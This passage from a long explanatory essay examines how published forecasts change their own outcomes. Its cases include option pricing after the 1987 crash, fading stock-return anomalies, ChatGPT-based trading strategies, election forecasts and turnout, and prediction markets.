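The difference in price can be large. Suppose an index stands at 100, interest is 5%, and a three-month put has a strike price of 80. At a volatility of 20%, the formula gives a price of about 3 cents, because a fall of more than 20 points is very unlikely if prices move smoothly. If traders price the put at an implied volatility of 30%, it costs 33 cents, eleven or twelve times as much.

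One explanation is that traders have feared another crash since 1987. A trader who thinks there is one chance in a hundred of a sudden fall to 50 within the three months should add about 30 cents to the value of the put, since the put would then pay 30. This accounts for nearly all of the difference. On this view, the skew is a lasting effect of the crash, and insurers who used the formula helped to end the period when option prices matched it.

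Alternatively, the formula may always have undervalued these puts, and the crash only exposed the mistake. Brisset takes this view of the theory as a whole. Scott Mixon found that nineteenth-century options also had higher implied volatilities at low strike prices, which supports this view because those traders had never heard of portfolio insurance. The two explanations are hard to separate because, under both, traders now allow for crashes. They differ over whether share prices were already prone to crash before anyone traded on the formula. The crash of 1929 suggests that they were, although portfolio insurance may have added to the risk.

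A third explanation concerns the supply of and demand for puts. *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (Rubinstein, 1988) argues that the crash undermined two things every insurance programme relied on, low trading costs and continuous prices. Most programmes still kept their clients above the promised minimum, but many did worse than expected. Investors who wanted a firm guarantee now had more reason to buy real puts. The dealers who sold these puts could not hedge them against a sudden fall either, so they charged more. In 2004 Nicolas Bollen and Robert Whaley found that the implied volatilities of index options rose when the public was buying index puts heavily, as one would expect if demand affects option prices.

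Demand for protection helps explain why the skew changes from week to week, but dealers would have little reason to charge extra if they thought crashes were impossible. Demand and fear of crashes therefore seem to work together. The change that began in October 1987 was probably a return to an older way of pricing, and the crash probably explains its timing.

### Three ways for a model to undermine itself

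MacKenzie and Bamford describe three mechanisms of counterperformativity, in which using a model makes the world less like the model. They treat the crash as an example of the first, hedging. Traders call the rate at which an option's delta changes as the share price moves its "gamma", which determines how much they must adjust a hedge. A trader who has to sell more and more as prices fall, or buy more and more as they rise, is in a "gamma trap". MacKenzie and Bamford think smaller gamma traps are fairly common but seldom reach the general news, because journalists would have to explain gamma.

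The second mechanism is gaming, and their example is the banking crisis of 2007 and 2008. Credit-rating agencies used mathematical models to rate bundles of mortgages and other loans, and let the banks that assembled the bundles download the models. Banks could then look for the bundle with the highest interest payments that would still get a top rating. Since riskier borrowers pay more interest, the banks were in effect looking for the riskiest loans that could get that rating. Subprime mortgage securities later defaulted at around a hundred times the rates that the agency Standard & Poor's had assumed in 2006.

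Venn's insurance tables failed for the same reason, when customers who had read them chose the category that suited them best. MacKenzie and Bamford consider the agency's assumptions defensible given past experience, and say that gaming helped make them false. But American house prices also fell, which would have raised defaults even on carefully chosen mortgages, so gaming cannot explain all of the hundredfold error.

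In the third mechanism, people choose a model to prevent what it describes. The Options Clearing Corporation guarantees every trade on American options exchanges, and collects deposits from trading firms in case they cannot pay. It used to set these deposits with a model based on the bell curve, in which very large price movements almost never happen. When one happened, the model's estimate of volatility rose sharply, and so did the deposits. Firms that had just lost money then had to deposit more immediately, which could force them to sell and move prices further.

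The corporation switched to a different family of curves, which the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had recommended for finance in the 1960s. These curves allow for frequent extreme movements, so a crash hardly changes the estimates, and deposits stay fairly steady. The corporation hoped that assuming disasters were likely would make them less likely, much as Jonah's warning to Nineveh averted the destruction it foretold. But the assumption worked through the size of deposits, so traders did not have to believe it. MacKenzie's interviews at the corporation establish what its staff intended, but not how many crashes the change prevented, if any.

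### When hedging steadies prices

Hedging can reduce price movements as well as amplify them. Suppose a dealer has sold a one-year call with a strike price of 100 and holds 0.64 of a share as a hedge. If the price falls from 100 to 90, the dealer needs only 0.43 of a share and sells the rest, just as a portfolio insurer would. A dealer who has bought the same call starts by selling 0.64 of a borrowed share. After the fall, this dealer needs to be short only 0.43 of a share, and so buys back 0.21.

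Every option has a buyer and a seller. If both hedge, their trades cancel out. If only the seller hedges, the hedging amplifies price movements, and if only the buyer does, it damps them. Both kinds of hedging took place in October 1987. The task force found that on Friday 16 October, when several index options expired, options traders accounted for 7% of gross sales of futures and 6% of gross purchases. Portfolio insurers, by contrast, nearly all traded in the same direction.

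The effect is strongest just before an option expires, because its delta then changes very quickly when the share price is near the strike price. The figures below are for a call with a strike price of 100, using the same interest rate and volatility as before.

| Time to expiry | Delta at a price of 99 | Delta at a price of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| One day | 0.22 | 0.79 |

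A dealer who has bought this call and hedges it must sell more than half a share if the price rises from 99 to 101 on the last day, and buy the same amount back if the price returns to 99. When many dealers do this, they pull the price towards 100.

In 2005, Sophie Ni, Neil Pearson and Allen Poteshman reported that American shares with options tended to close at or very near a strike price on the days the options expired, while shares without options did not. They attributed the clustering partly to market makers' hedging and partly to other traders who deliberately pushed prices. The comparison with shares that have no options makes this better evidence of an effect on prices than anything from the crash, when the whole market fell at once, though the price movements were far smaller than those of 1987.

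Since 2022, traders have been able to buy S&P 500 options that expire the same day on every trading day, so a large amount of hedging now happens in the hours before an option expires. This revived the fear of a gamma trap. Chukwuma Dim, Bjorn Eraker and Grigory Vilkov found that market makers' positions in these options tended to be followed by calmer trading later in the day, as would be expected if market makers had mostly bought options from customers. But Jonathan Brogaard, Jaehee Han and Peter Won linked heavier trading in same-day options to larger price swings.

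The two findings could both be true, because the number of options traded does not show who ends up holding them. When customers mainly sell options, market makers buy the index as it falls. If customers rush to buy puts instead, the market makers who sell them have to sell the index as it falls, as the insurers did in 1987.

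## Stock-market patterns that fade once they are published

Portfolio insurers hurt one another by all selling at the same signal. Investors who act on the same tip about which shares to buy also hurt one another, though less dramatically, by making the tip unprofitable.

Suppose a share trades at 100, and an analyst has good evidence that it will be worth 110 in a year. The fair return for a share this risky is 5%, so someone who buys at 100 can expect twice that. Once the analyst publishes the forecast, investors who believe it have a reason to keep buying until the price reaches 110/1.05, or about 104.76. At that price, a rise to 110 gives new buyers only the fair 5%.

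The share may well reach 110, but the forecast of a 10% return will be wrong for everyone except those who bought before the price moved. In the notation used earlier, p and y₀ are both 10% and R(p) is 5%, so publication has made an accurate forecast wrong. If investors always trade away any excess return they hear about, the only return forecast that can come true after publication is 5%, which doesn't help anyone looking for a bargain.

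Finance journals have described hundreds of company characteristics, called return predictors or anomalies, that seem to show which shares will do better than others. Publishing these forecasts could make them fail. One of the best-known predictors is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well.

### Separating publication from luck

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 predictors from 80 studies. For each, they calculated the monthly return from buying the top-ranked 20% of shares and selling short the bottom-ranked 20%.

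A researcher who tries enough rules on old data will find some that worked by luck. A lucky rule should stop working on new data whether or not anyone publishes it, but publication can affect a rule only once investors know about it. McLean and Pontiff therefore split the history of each rule they studied into three periods. The middle period, from the end of the original study's data until a journal published the study, lasted 56 months on average.

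| Period | Average monthly return | Fall from the original sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication, up to 2013 | 0.264% | 58% |

The percentages come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from what the averages imply.

If the predictors had worked only by luck, their returns would have dropped to about zero in the middle period. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall as the most that luck can explain, because some investors read papers in draft and may already have been trading on them. On that basis, publication explains at least 32 percentage points of the total decline.

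They also found signs that people were trading on the published research. Trading volume in the relevant shares rose after publication. Short sellers had already bet slightly more against the worst-ranked shares than against the best-ranked ones, and this difference roughly tripled after publication. A predictor's returns tended to move with those of other unpublished predictors before publication and with those of published ones afterwards, as one would expect if the same funds were trading on the whole published list.

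### Cheaper trading

Trading also became much cheaper over these years. In 2001, for example, American exchanges finished switching share prices from fractions of a dollar to cents. So arbitrage might have reduced the returns even if the patterns had not been published.

McLean and Pontiff checked this by comparing predictors within the same month, which removes anything that affects all of them equally. The fall after publication was still 53%. But cheaper trading may have affected some predictors more than others. LeCompte, in *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade*, summarises a 2024 paper by Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues that links 61% of the decay in 204 anomalies to easier trading, especially the switch to quoting prices in cents, and a smaller share to publication. However, *Have Capital Market Anomalies Worldwide Attenuated in the Recent Era* (2018) re-examined earlier American evidence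 for the trading explanation and found it not fully robust.

The two causes, publication and low trading costs, also depend on each other. Investors won't trade on a published pattern if trading costs more than the pattern pays, and low costs don't help investors who don't know about the pattern. So it may be impossible to say exactly how much of the decay each one caused.

### Patterns that nobody had published

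In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) searched for patterns without using any theory. They computed 29,000 ratios from company accounts and kept those that had predicted returns during the years covered by the published studies. After those years, published predictors earned 53% of their original returns on average, and the selected ratios earned 51%. The similar declines make it harder to attribute the fading to publication.

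One possible reply is that the mined ratios measured many of the same things as the published research, such as how heavily companies invest or how many new shares they issue. A fund that sells shares in heavily investing companies reduces the returns to every ratio related to investment, including ones nobody has written about. Peer review may also have selected sounder patterns, which would hide some of the effect of publication. Both replies are plausible, but the comparison makes it hard to attribute the whole 32 points to publication.

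Luck may also matter more than McLean and Pontiff allowed. In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) found that the Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by volatility) of 72 strategies fell by 43% after publication. Strategies tended to fade more if they used complicated formulas or if their original success depended on a few observations, both of which are signs of luck. Measures of how easily arbitrageurs could trade a strategy added almost nothing to the explanation. The year of publication was the best predictor, with newer strategies fading more. This is consistent with either luck or arbitrage, since recent researchers may have searched harder for patterns and recent investors may have reacted faster.

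The timing of the decay suggests that luck was not the main cause. If it were, returns should have fallen as soon as the original data ended, but McLean and Pontiff found no fall in the first 12 months. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) reports that returns were down by about 25% after three years, 40% after five and 50% after ten. Chen and colleagues found that the strongest patterns in data from 1963 to 1980 kept their full strength, on average, until 2004, then dropped to about 40% of it. A pattern that lasts another 24 years is unlikely to be a fluke, so something in the market probably changed. Published research and cheap electronic trading are both possible causes.

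### Other countries

*Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2018) examined 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets. In the United States, the anomalies' returns fell by 62% after publication, much as McLean and Pontiff had found. Returns did not fall reliably in any other country, and estimates for groups of foreign markets ranged from a 19% decrease to a 42% increase.

Returns in other countries are further evidence that the patterns were not due to luck. Most of the original studies used American data, and a fluke in American prices should not show up elsewhere. Yet after the original sample periods, foreign returns from the same patterns were about two thirds of the original American returns.

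The same result counts against the idea that publication alone removes a pattern, because investors everywhere can read the journals. Jacobs and Müller think that barriers between national markets keep arbitrageurs out. They repeated the comparison using only larger companies, and only anomalies that had been similarly profitable in the United States and abroad. Returns fell after publication by 25% to 38% abroad and by 76% to 82% in the United States, though most of their foreign estimates in tests of this kind were too imprecise to rule out no change. A published forecast apparently has little effect on a market until people with enough money trade on it there.

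### Faster prices and smaller profits

In *Publication Effect*, Ivković and Zekhnini (2026) used 34 predictors based on accounting figures to study share prices in the days after companies released their accounts. Before the predictors were published, shares that ranked high on them beat low-ranking shares by about 0.19% in the three days around the release, then drifted further ahead for months. After publication, the three-day gap rose to about 0.67% and little drift followed. The monthly return from the usual strategy of buying months after the accounts come out fell from 0.53% to 0.19%.

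Companies that the predictors ranked highly still beat earnings expectations by about as much as before publication. This is like the share in the opening example jumping straight to 104.76 and still reaching 110 a year later. Luck is a poor explanation, because a fluke would give investors no reason to react faster. However, markets were also speeding up for other reasons, which may account for part of the change.

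Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, show how little profit remains. Their figures are for the median of about 200 published anomalies.

| Period | Monthly return, all shares | Monthly return without the smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

The last figure is about 1% a year before trading costs. Chen and Welch conclude that the anomalies were real but that investors have largely traded them away. They divided the data by calendar date rather than by each anomaly's publication date, so their figures combine the effects of publication and cheaper trading.

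### Forecasts from language models

If published forecasts lose their value as investors adopt them, forecasts from widely available language models should too. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked ChatGPT whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, and tested a strategy of trading on its answers. The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024.

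They call this only suggestive evidence that wider use reduced the profits. The largest drop came too early to fit that explanation, since OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, but the later decline fits better. In i3-invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira said the basic strategy had probably already stopped working.

Newer models have also done worse in later periods. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), the scores of three leading models fell by roughly 15 to 45 points between the first and third test periods, and in the third a simple momentum rule beat all of them. But the models predicted gains about 70% of the time, when only 51% of returns were positive, so their scores could have fallen because the later period suited them less, even if nobody else was using the models.

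*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) gives a theoretical model of how wider use of language models could erode trading profits. Investors whose systems learn from the same data make similar trades, so each system may predict prices more accurately while all the investors earn less. This is plausible, but none of these results isolates the effect of wider use. A better test would compare shares that users of language models trade heavily with similar shares they ignore.

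### Why some patterns last

*Out of Sample Alphas* (2025) lists three common explanations for patterns that survive publication: risk, trading costs and other limits on arbitrage.

The economist John Cochrane argued that a high return will persist if it is a reward for risk. Suppose the price of the share in the opening example tends to collapse in recessions, when investors can least afford a loss. They may then require a return of 10% to hold it, in which case 100 is already the right price and the forecast gives them no reason to buy. The theory is sound, but it doesn't seem to explain many of the published patterns. Chen and colleagues found that the original papers attributed only 18% of predictors to risk, and that the returns on these persisted no better than the returns on the rest.

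Trading costs can preserve a pattern that investors can't profit from. If buying and later selling the share costs 2% of its price, investors will stop bidding up the price at about 102.80. The remaining 7% return looks like an anomaly, but after costs it is only the fair 5%. Chen and Welch cite an estimate that the average anomaly has lost about 0.01% a month after costs since 2005.

Arbitrage can also be risky. Someone who sells an overpriced share short may be right about its value and still run out of money if the price rises further before it falls. McLean and Pontiff found higher returns for predictors that relied on thinly traded shares or shares with large price swings unrelated to the wider market.

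Publication can even make a strategy look better for a while, if new investors push up the price by buying the shares that earlier followers already hold. This might explain why momentum returns rose after a well-known 1993 paper described them, though nobody has shown that it does. The rise did not last. Chen and Welch put the median return on momentum strategies since 2006 at 0.05% a month, excluding the smallest companies.

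### Enforcing a price and using up a profit

Arbitrage helped make the Black-Scholes-Merton formula more accurate, but it makes forecasts of excess returns less accurate, because the formula predicts option prices while the forecasts predict returns that arbitrage reduces. In the earlier example from Black's sheets, traders who sold the $110 call at $2.00 pushed its price towards the $1.19 on the sheet, which made the sheet more accurate.

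Suppose a newsletter had presented the same advice as a profit forecast, telling readers that they could make 81 cents by selling this call. The same sales would have shrunk that profit and made the forecast wrong. When traders act on a price relation, they push prices closer to it, which uses up the profit available from the gap.

The same research can therefore support both a self-fulfilling prediction and a self-defeating one. In the opening example, an analyst who says the share is worth 104.76 today will see the price move to that level, but an analyst who uses the same evidence to promise buyers a 10% return will be wrong.

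Arbitrage is unlikely to remove every profit, because finding mispriced shares takes time and money. If prices were always right, nobody would have a reason to do this work, and errors would return. Profits should therefore shrink until they roughly cover the cost of the search.

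## Election polls and forecasts

Investors who believe a forecast of high returns tend to make it wrong, but voters who read that a candidate is ahead can move toward that candidate or away. Some may switch to the leader because they like to back a winner or assume that so many people must have good reasons for their choice. Political scientists call this the bandwagon effect. Others may switch to the trailing candidate, which is called the underdog effect.

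A forecast can also change who votes. If the result looks certain, some people on both sides may stay at home. Vote shares don't change if both sides lose the same proportion of their voters. But if a candidate with 54% support loses one supporter in twenty and the opponent loses none, the candidate's share falls to 52.7%.

### Finding a forecast that comes true

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani asked in *The Predictability of Social Events* whether a public forecast can be right even though it changes the outcome. They were thinking mainly of prices, and Herbert Simon asked the same question about elections that year. The difficulty seemed to be that if a forecaster adjusted a forecast to allow for voters' reactions, voters would react differently to the new forecast, which would then need adjusting too, and so on without end.

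All three concluded that a correct public forecast is possible in principle, as long as the response function R is continuous. This means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The proof for a single vote share is short. Write the forecast p and the result R(p) as shares between 0 and 1, and consider the gap between them:

g(p) = R(p) − p

If the forecast is 0, the result cannot be lower, so g(0) is zero or positive. If the forecast is 1, the result cannot be higher, so g(1) is zero or negative. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere, and at that point R(p) = p, so the forecast comes true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as drawing a line from the left side of a square to the right without lifting the pencil. The line must touch the diagonal. For forecasts of several quantities, the proof uses a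 more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

Suppose a candidate would get 54% without a forecast, and there are underdog voters. For every point by which the forecast puts the candidate above 50%, the candidate loses 0.4 points:

R(p) = 0.74 − 0.4p

Suppose a candidate's vote share is 0.74 − 0.4p after a forecaster publishes a forecast of p. If the forecaster publishes 54%, the candidate gets 52.4%. The forecast that comes true is the solution of p = 0.74 − 0.4p, which is about 52.9%. A forecast above 60% would make the candidate lose.

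Now suppose that voters join the bandwagon instead, so that the candidate gains 0.4 points for every point above 50%:

R(p) = 0.34 + 0.4p

With a bandwagon effect, publishing a forecast of 54% produces a result of 55.6%, and the forecast that comes true when published is about 56.7%. Publication therefore makes the 54% forecast wrong by 1.6 points, the same error as under the underdog effect, although it would have been right if kept secret. The forecasts of 52.9% and 56.7% would both have been wrong if kept secret, but publishing them makes them true. Both are self-fulfilling prophecies in Merton's strict sense, including the 52.9% forecast, which relies on voters who favour the underdog.

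A forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast for the underdog effect gets 54%, 52.4%, 53.0%, 52.8% and so on, settling at 52.9%, a forecast that would come true. If voters reacted more strongly, with the candidate losing 1.5 points for every point the forecast was above 50%, successive forecasts would swing more and more widely, from 54% to 48%, 57% and 43.5%. But a forecast of 51.6% would still come true, and a forecaster who knew how strongly voters react could calculate it directly.

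Publishing a forecast of a candidate's chance of winning can also change that chance. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple model in which the closer a forecast is to certainty, the more it pulls the true probability back towards 50%, because the favourite's supporters stay at home. If the candidate's chance is 80% without a forecast, publishing 80% lowers it to about 69%. A forecast of 73% would be accurate, because publishing it would lower the chance to 73%.

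### Limits of the theorem

The theorem can fail if the response jumps. Suppose the candidate's supporters relax when a forecast gives the candidate more than 50%, so that the candidate gets 48%, but otherwise rally, so that the candidate gets 53%. No forecast then comes true, because a forecast of a win leads to a loss and any other forecast leads to a win. With a pure bandwagon, a higher forecast never lowers the result, and a theorem by the mathematician Alfred Tarski implies that some forecast will then come true even if the response jumps.

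*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can cope with jumps by choosing forecasts partly at random. In the example, the forecaster could publish 50.0% with a probability of 40% and 50.1% otherwise. The average result would be 50%, almost exactly the average forecast, although each forecast would miss by two or three points. The method does not require knowing in advance how a forecast will affect the result, but it needs many past forecasts and results to learn from, and a country holds few national elections. Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be accurate but useless. If calling a race a toss-up always made it one, a forecaster who said this about every race would get the odds right but never help anyone tell one race from another.

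More than one forecast may also be self-fulfilling. A small party might need 5% of the vote to enter parliament and have loyal voters who make up 3% of the electorate, while another 5% would vote for it only if they expected it to get in. A forecast of either 3% or 8% would then come true if voters believed it, much as calm and panic were both possible in the Diamond-Dybvig bank. A forecaster whom voters believed could in effect choose between the two results.

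Grunberg and Modigliani thought that a forecaster who could predict accurately in private would find it little harder to do so in public. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that their forecaster has to know a lot, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half of the underdog voters in the example believed it, the right number to publish would be 53.3% instead of 52.9%. A forecaster who published 52.9% anyway would miss by only about half a point, but the error would matter more if voters reacted strongly.

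Palacio-Vera's own model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it, because people revise their expectations after each mistake. This result may apply better to drivers avoiding traffic jams, who can learn every morning, than to voters in a single election. If everyone is a tracker, a forecast that everyone believes can come true even when no accurate private forecast was possible.

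Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

The cosmologist John Barrow raised a more basic objection to Simon's proof, arguing that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to choices because they are discrete, and a voter cannot cast 0.4 of a vote. He was right that an exact solution may not exist. In the underdog example with 1,000 voters, a forecast of 529 votes would produce 528, and a forecast of 528 would produce 529. But a one-vote error is small among 1,000 voters, and among a million it would be only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Discrete choices are a serious problem only if many people change their minds at the same forecast, as in the example where the result jumped from 53% to 48%.

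### Voting after the result is known

How much these effects matter depends on how strongly real voters react to polls. This reaction is hard to measure because close elections differ from one-sided ones in many ways. For example, parties campaign harder in close races, which raises turnout whether or not anyone reads the polls.

French law accidentally provided a good test of whether learning the result affects voting. Until 2005, all of France voted on Sundays, including its territories in the Caribbean and the Pacific. At 8 p.m. Paris time, television channels announced estimates usually within a percentage point of the final result. It was still early afternoon in Martinique and morning in French Polynesia, so many people there voted in presidential elections after learning who had won. A reform then moved voting in the western territories to Saturday, a day before the mainland.

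*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares these territories with French territories further east, which had always voted before the results came out. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the western territories and from 55% to 64% in the eastern ones. The paper estimates that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. Some of its simpler comparisons, which cover all of France from 1981 to 2012, give an effect of 6 points.

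To test whether western voters simply preferred voting on Saturdays, Morton and colleagues checked parliamentary elections, in which the local seat was still undecided when people voted. They found no significant change in turnout, which supports their explanation, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a change of several percentage points.

The French estimate is probably close to the largest effect a forecast could have on turnout. The western territories had about 1.5% of the electorate, so by the time their people voted, they could almost never change the result. An ordinary poll leaves much more doubt about who will win. In the second round of the 2017 presidential election, Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls while mainland voters could still vote. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* compares turnout at different times of day and in different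 elections, and estimates that the polls lowered turnout by 3 to 4 percentage points.

News of a close race can raise turnout. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied Swiss referendums using daily counts of postal votes in Geneva. Turnout rose sharply just after the release of a poll that showed a close race, and had not been rising beforehand. This timing makes it unlikely that heavier campaigning explains the whole increase. They also found that the effect was larger where newspapers reported the polls most, and that the side that was behind benefited somewhat.

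An exit poll may have been self-defeating in Denmark's 2009 referendum on letting a monarch's first-born daughter inherit the throne. The proposal needed the support of 40% of all registered voters, and the poll suggested that too few people were voting for it to pass. Turnout then rose in the last hours, and the proposal passed. Some observers credited the exit poll, but nobody knows how many of the late voters would have voted anyway.

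Experiments in which researchers tell voters that a race is close have had mixed results. Telephone calls raised turnout among the people who answered, but postcards had no detectable effect, perhaps because many people didn't read them.

### An 87% chance of winning

Since 2008, many American news organisations have published each candidate's chance of winning as well as the expected vote share. The two numbers can give very different impressions of the same race. Journalists used to call a race a dead heat if polls put a candidate at 52% with a margin of error of four points. That margin is about two standard errors, so the candidate is one standard error ahead of a tie. If polling errors follow a bell curve, the candidate has an 84% chance of winning.

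In 2016 most forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and she lost. She later said that people had apologised to her for not voting, which they had thought she didn't need them to do. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes tested whether such forecasts could discourage people from voting.

In one experiment, 4,151 Americans saw a forecast for an imaginary Senate race between a candidate who shared their views and one who did not. Some read that their candidate would get 55% of the vote, and on average they expected a vote share of 56.5%. Others read that their candidate had an 87% chance of winning, and on average they expected 64.6% of the vote, which would be a landslide. Nearly 9% of the people who saw only a chance of winning gave roughly that percentage as their estimate of the vote share.

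The second experiment was a game with real money, played by 1,171 people over five rounds. Each player belonged to a team, could pay $1 to vote for it, and gained $2 if it won or lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, players saw a forecast of their team's vote share and chance of winning, both chosen at random by the researchers. A stated chance of winning 20 points from even, such as 70%, reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points from even reduced it by 6.9.

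The predicted vote share had no detectable effect. However, the shares varied only between 40% and 60%, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that a point of vote share mattered as much as a point of probability.

Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said the study contradicted its own hypothesis because people who saw probabilities were underconfident. Participants who read that their candidate had an 87% chance of winning did underestimate it, putting it at 70% on average. But those who read the vote share put it at 60%, so the probability did make people more confident, as Westwood and colleagues had claimed. To reconcile the two views, political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested that people vote when a race feels like a toss-up, and that a 70% chance feels less like one than a 60% chance.

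FiveThirtyEight's podcast also questioned whether the two versions of the forecast were equivalent. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper*, Messing defends the calculation, but his figures support the critics. Half of the participants who saw a vote share without a win probability were also shown a margin of error of two points. If that margin is taken literally, a candidate at 55% is almost certain to win. Messing gets 87% by using the spread between individual polls, about 4.5 points, instead of the much smaller uncertainty in their average. The mismatch doesn't explain the result, however, because the people who saw the less certain forecast were the ones who expected a landslide.

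Oleg Urminsky and Luxi Shen also found that people shown a candidate's chance of winning had more extreme expectations than people shown a predicted margin, but across four of their studies with 854 people, the type of forecast had no significant effect on whether people said they would vote. Gelman (2020) argues in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* that these results are too noisy to settle the matter. Saying that one will vote also takes no effort. In the first experiment by Westwood and colleagues, 93% of participants said they would, which left little room to detect a difference.

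Even if probabilities keep people at home, they change the result only if they keep more of one side's supporters at home. The game provides no evidence of this, because players reacted about equally whether their team was ahead or behind. Westwood and colleagues argue that in 2016 the forecasts reached more Democrats than Republicans, since the sites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences. In surveys going back to 1952, people who expected a clear win for one candidate were two or three percentage points less likely to vote, and in 2016 an unusually large share of Democrats expected one.

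Clinton lost Michigan in 2016 by 0.2 percentage points, so about one extra voter for every 200 she had would have won her the state. A small effect of forecasts on turnout could therefore have mattered there, but nobody has shown that it did. Some Democrats would have been confident even without a published probability of her winning, because ordinary polls also showed her ahead.

### Do voters change sides?

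The evidence for bandwagon and underdog effects is less clear than the evidence on turnout. Morton and colleagues found that before the French reform, candidates with bigger leads on the mainland also tended to have bigger leads in the western territories, and that this relationship reversed afterwards. They interpret this as a bandwagon effect. However, their data include only two elections after the reform, with two rounds each, so the reversal could reflect who ran in those years and how popular they were in the Caribbean. Vote totals also cannot distinguish people who switched to the winner from supporters of the winner who became more eager to vote.

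*Bandwagon and Underdog Effects in Minimal-Information Elections* (Fleitas, 1971), an early American experiment, found that poll results alone did not make people switch, even when they knew little about the candidates. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute the bandwagon and underdog effects to different motives. On their account, bandwagon voters use the majority's choice as a mental shortcut, while underdog voters are concerned about fairness. If so, both effects could occur in the same election and largely cancel out, and a poll might change many votes while hardly affecting the total.

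There is also some evidence that polls help leaders in close races. *On Public Opinion Polls and Voter Turnout* compares polls with results in elections for American state governors between 1990 and 2005. The leading party won by more than the polls predicted, but only where the electorate was closely divided. Its supporters may have turned out in greater numbers, the opposite of the complacency that Clinton described, or polls in close races may tend to understate the lead.

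### Betting on what someone will do

Betting markets produce forecasts too. If a contract pays $1 when a party wins and nothing when it loses, a price of 60 cents implies roughly a 60% chance of winning. Traders also react to other forecasts. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's live model handled some early results incorrectly and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. The price of a Republican win on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50 cents. FiveThirtyEight then corrected its model, and the Democrats won the House.

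Someone who hopes to create a bandwagon effect might buy contracts on a betting market to make a candidate look stronger. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found that one trader on the betting site Intrade lost close to $4 million backing Mitt Romney in the last two weeks of the 2012 presidential campaign. They thought the trader may have been trying to keep up the morale of Romney's supporters and donors, though a stubborn gambler might have made the same bets. Romney lost, and there is no sign that the price affected the vote.

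Many newer bets concern what one person will say or do, and that person can settle them far more easily than an election. In October 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet on which words people would say during a call about the quarterly results of Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the market and read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3" to make sure those words had come up. People who had bet on them won. The sums were small, totaling a little over $80,000, and Armstrong later said he had done it spontaneously.

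If traders betting on which words an executive would say had known that he would read out every word on the list, each contract should have cost almost $1, and that price would have been right. The outcome is harder to forecast if the executive wants to make money from it. If a contract that pays $1 when a word is said costs 10 cents, an executive can buy it, say the word and make 90 cents. If it costs 90 cents, the executive can bet against it for 10 cents, avoid the word and make the same profit. The closer the price is to $0 or $1, the more the executive gains by making the forecast wrong, at least until the executive's own bets move the price. An exchange can ban executives from betting on what they will say, but that would not stop one from reading out the words for fun.

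## Predictions about pupils and patients

Pupils and patients usually have limited control over whether predictions about them come true, because someone else acts on the prediction. A teacher who expects a child to do badly may offer less help, and a doctor who expects a patient to die may stop treatment. If the child then does badly or the patient dies, the result looks like evidence that the teacher or doctor was right.

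### Black workers and white unions

Merton told his parable of the bank mainly to explain relations between Black and white Americans. His first example was trade unions that refused to admit Black workers. In his account, the white members did not think they were prejudiced. They said that Black workers newly arrived from the rural South had no experience of collective bargaining, accepted less than the going wage and took strikers' jobs.

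Thousands of Black workers took strikers' jobs after the First World War. They were out of work, and their exclusion from unions kept them out of many jobs that employers offered them only during strikes. Those who accepted confirmed the union members' view of them, which gave the union another reason to keep them out.

Merton argued that exclusion caused the strikebreaking. His evidence was that Black strikebreakers had almost disappeared from industries where unions had started to admit Black workers. The comparison is sensible, but he gave no figures, and the unions that changed their rules may have differed from the others. A union that seldom went on strike had less to fear from admitting supposed strikebreakers, and would have seen little strikebreaking afterwards anyway. Merton's explanation is still plausible, since union members have a reason to support a strike when they share in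 what it wins.

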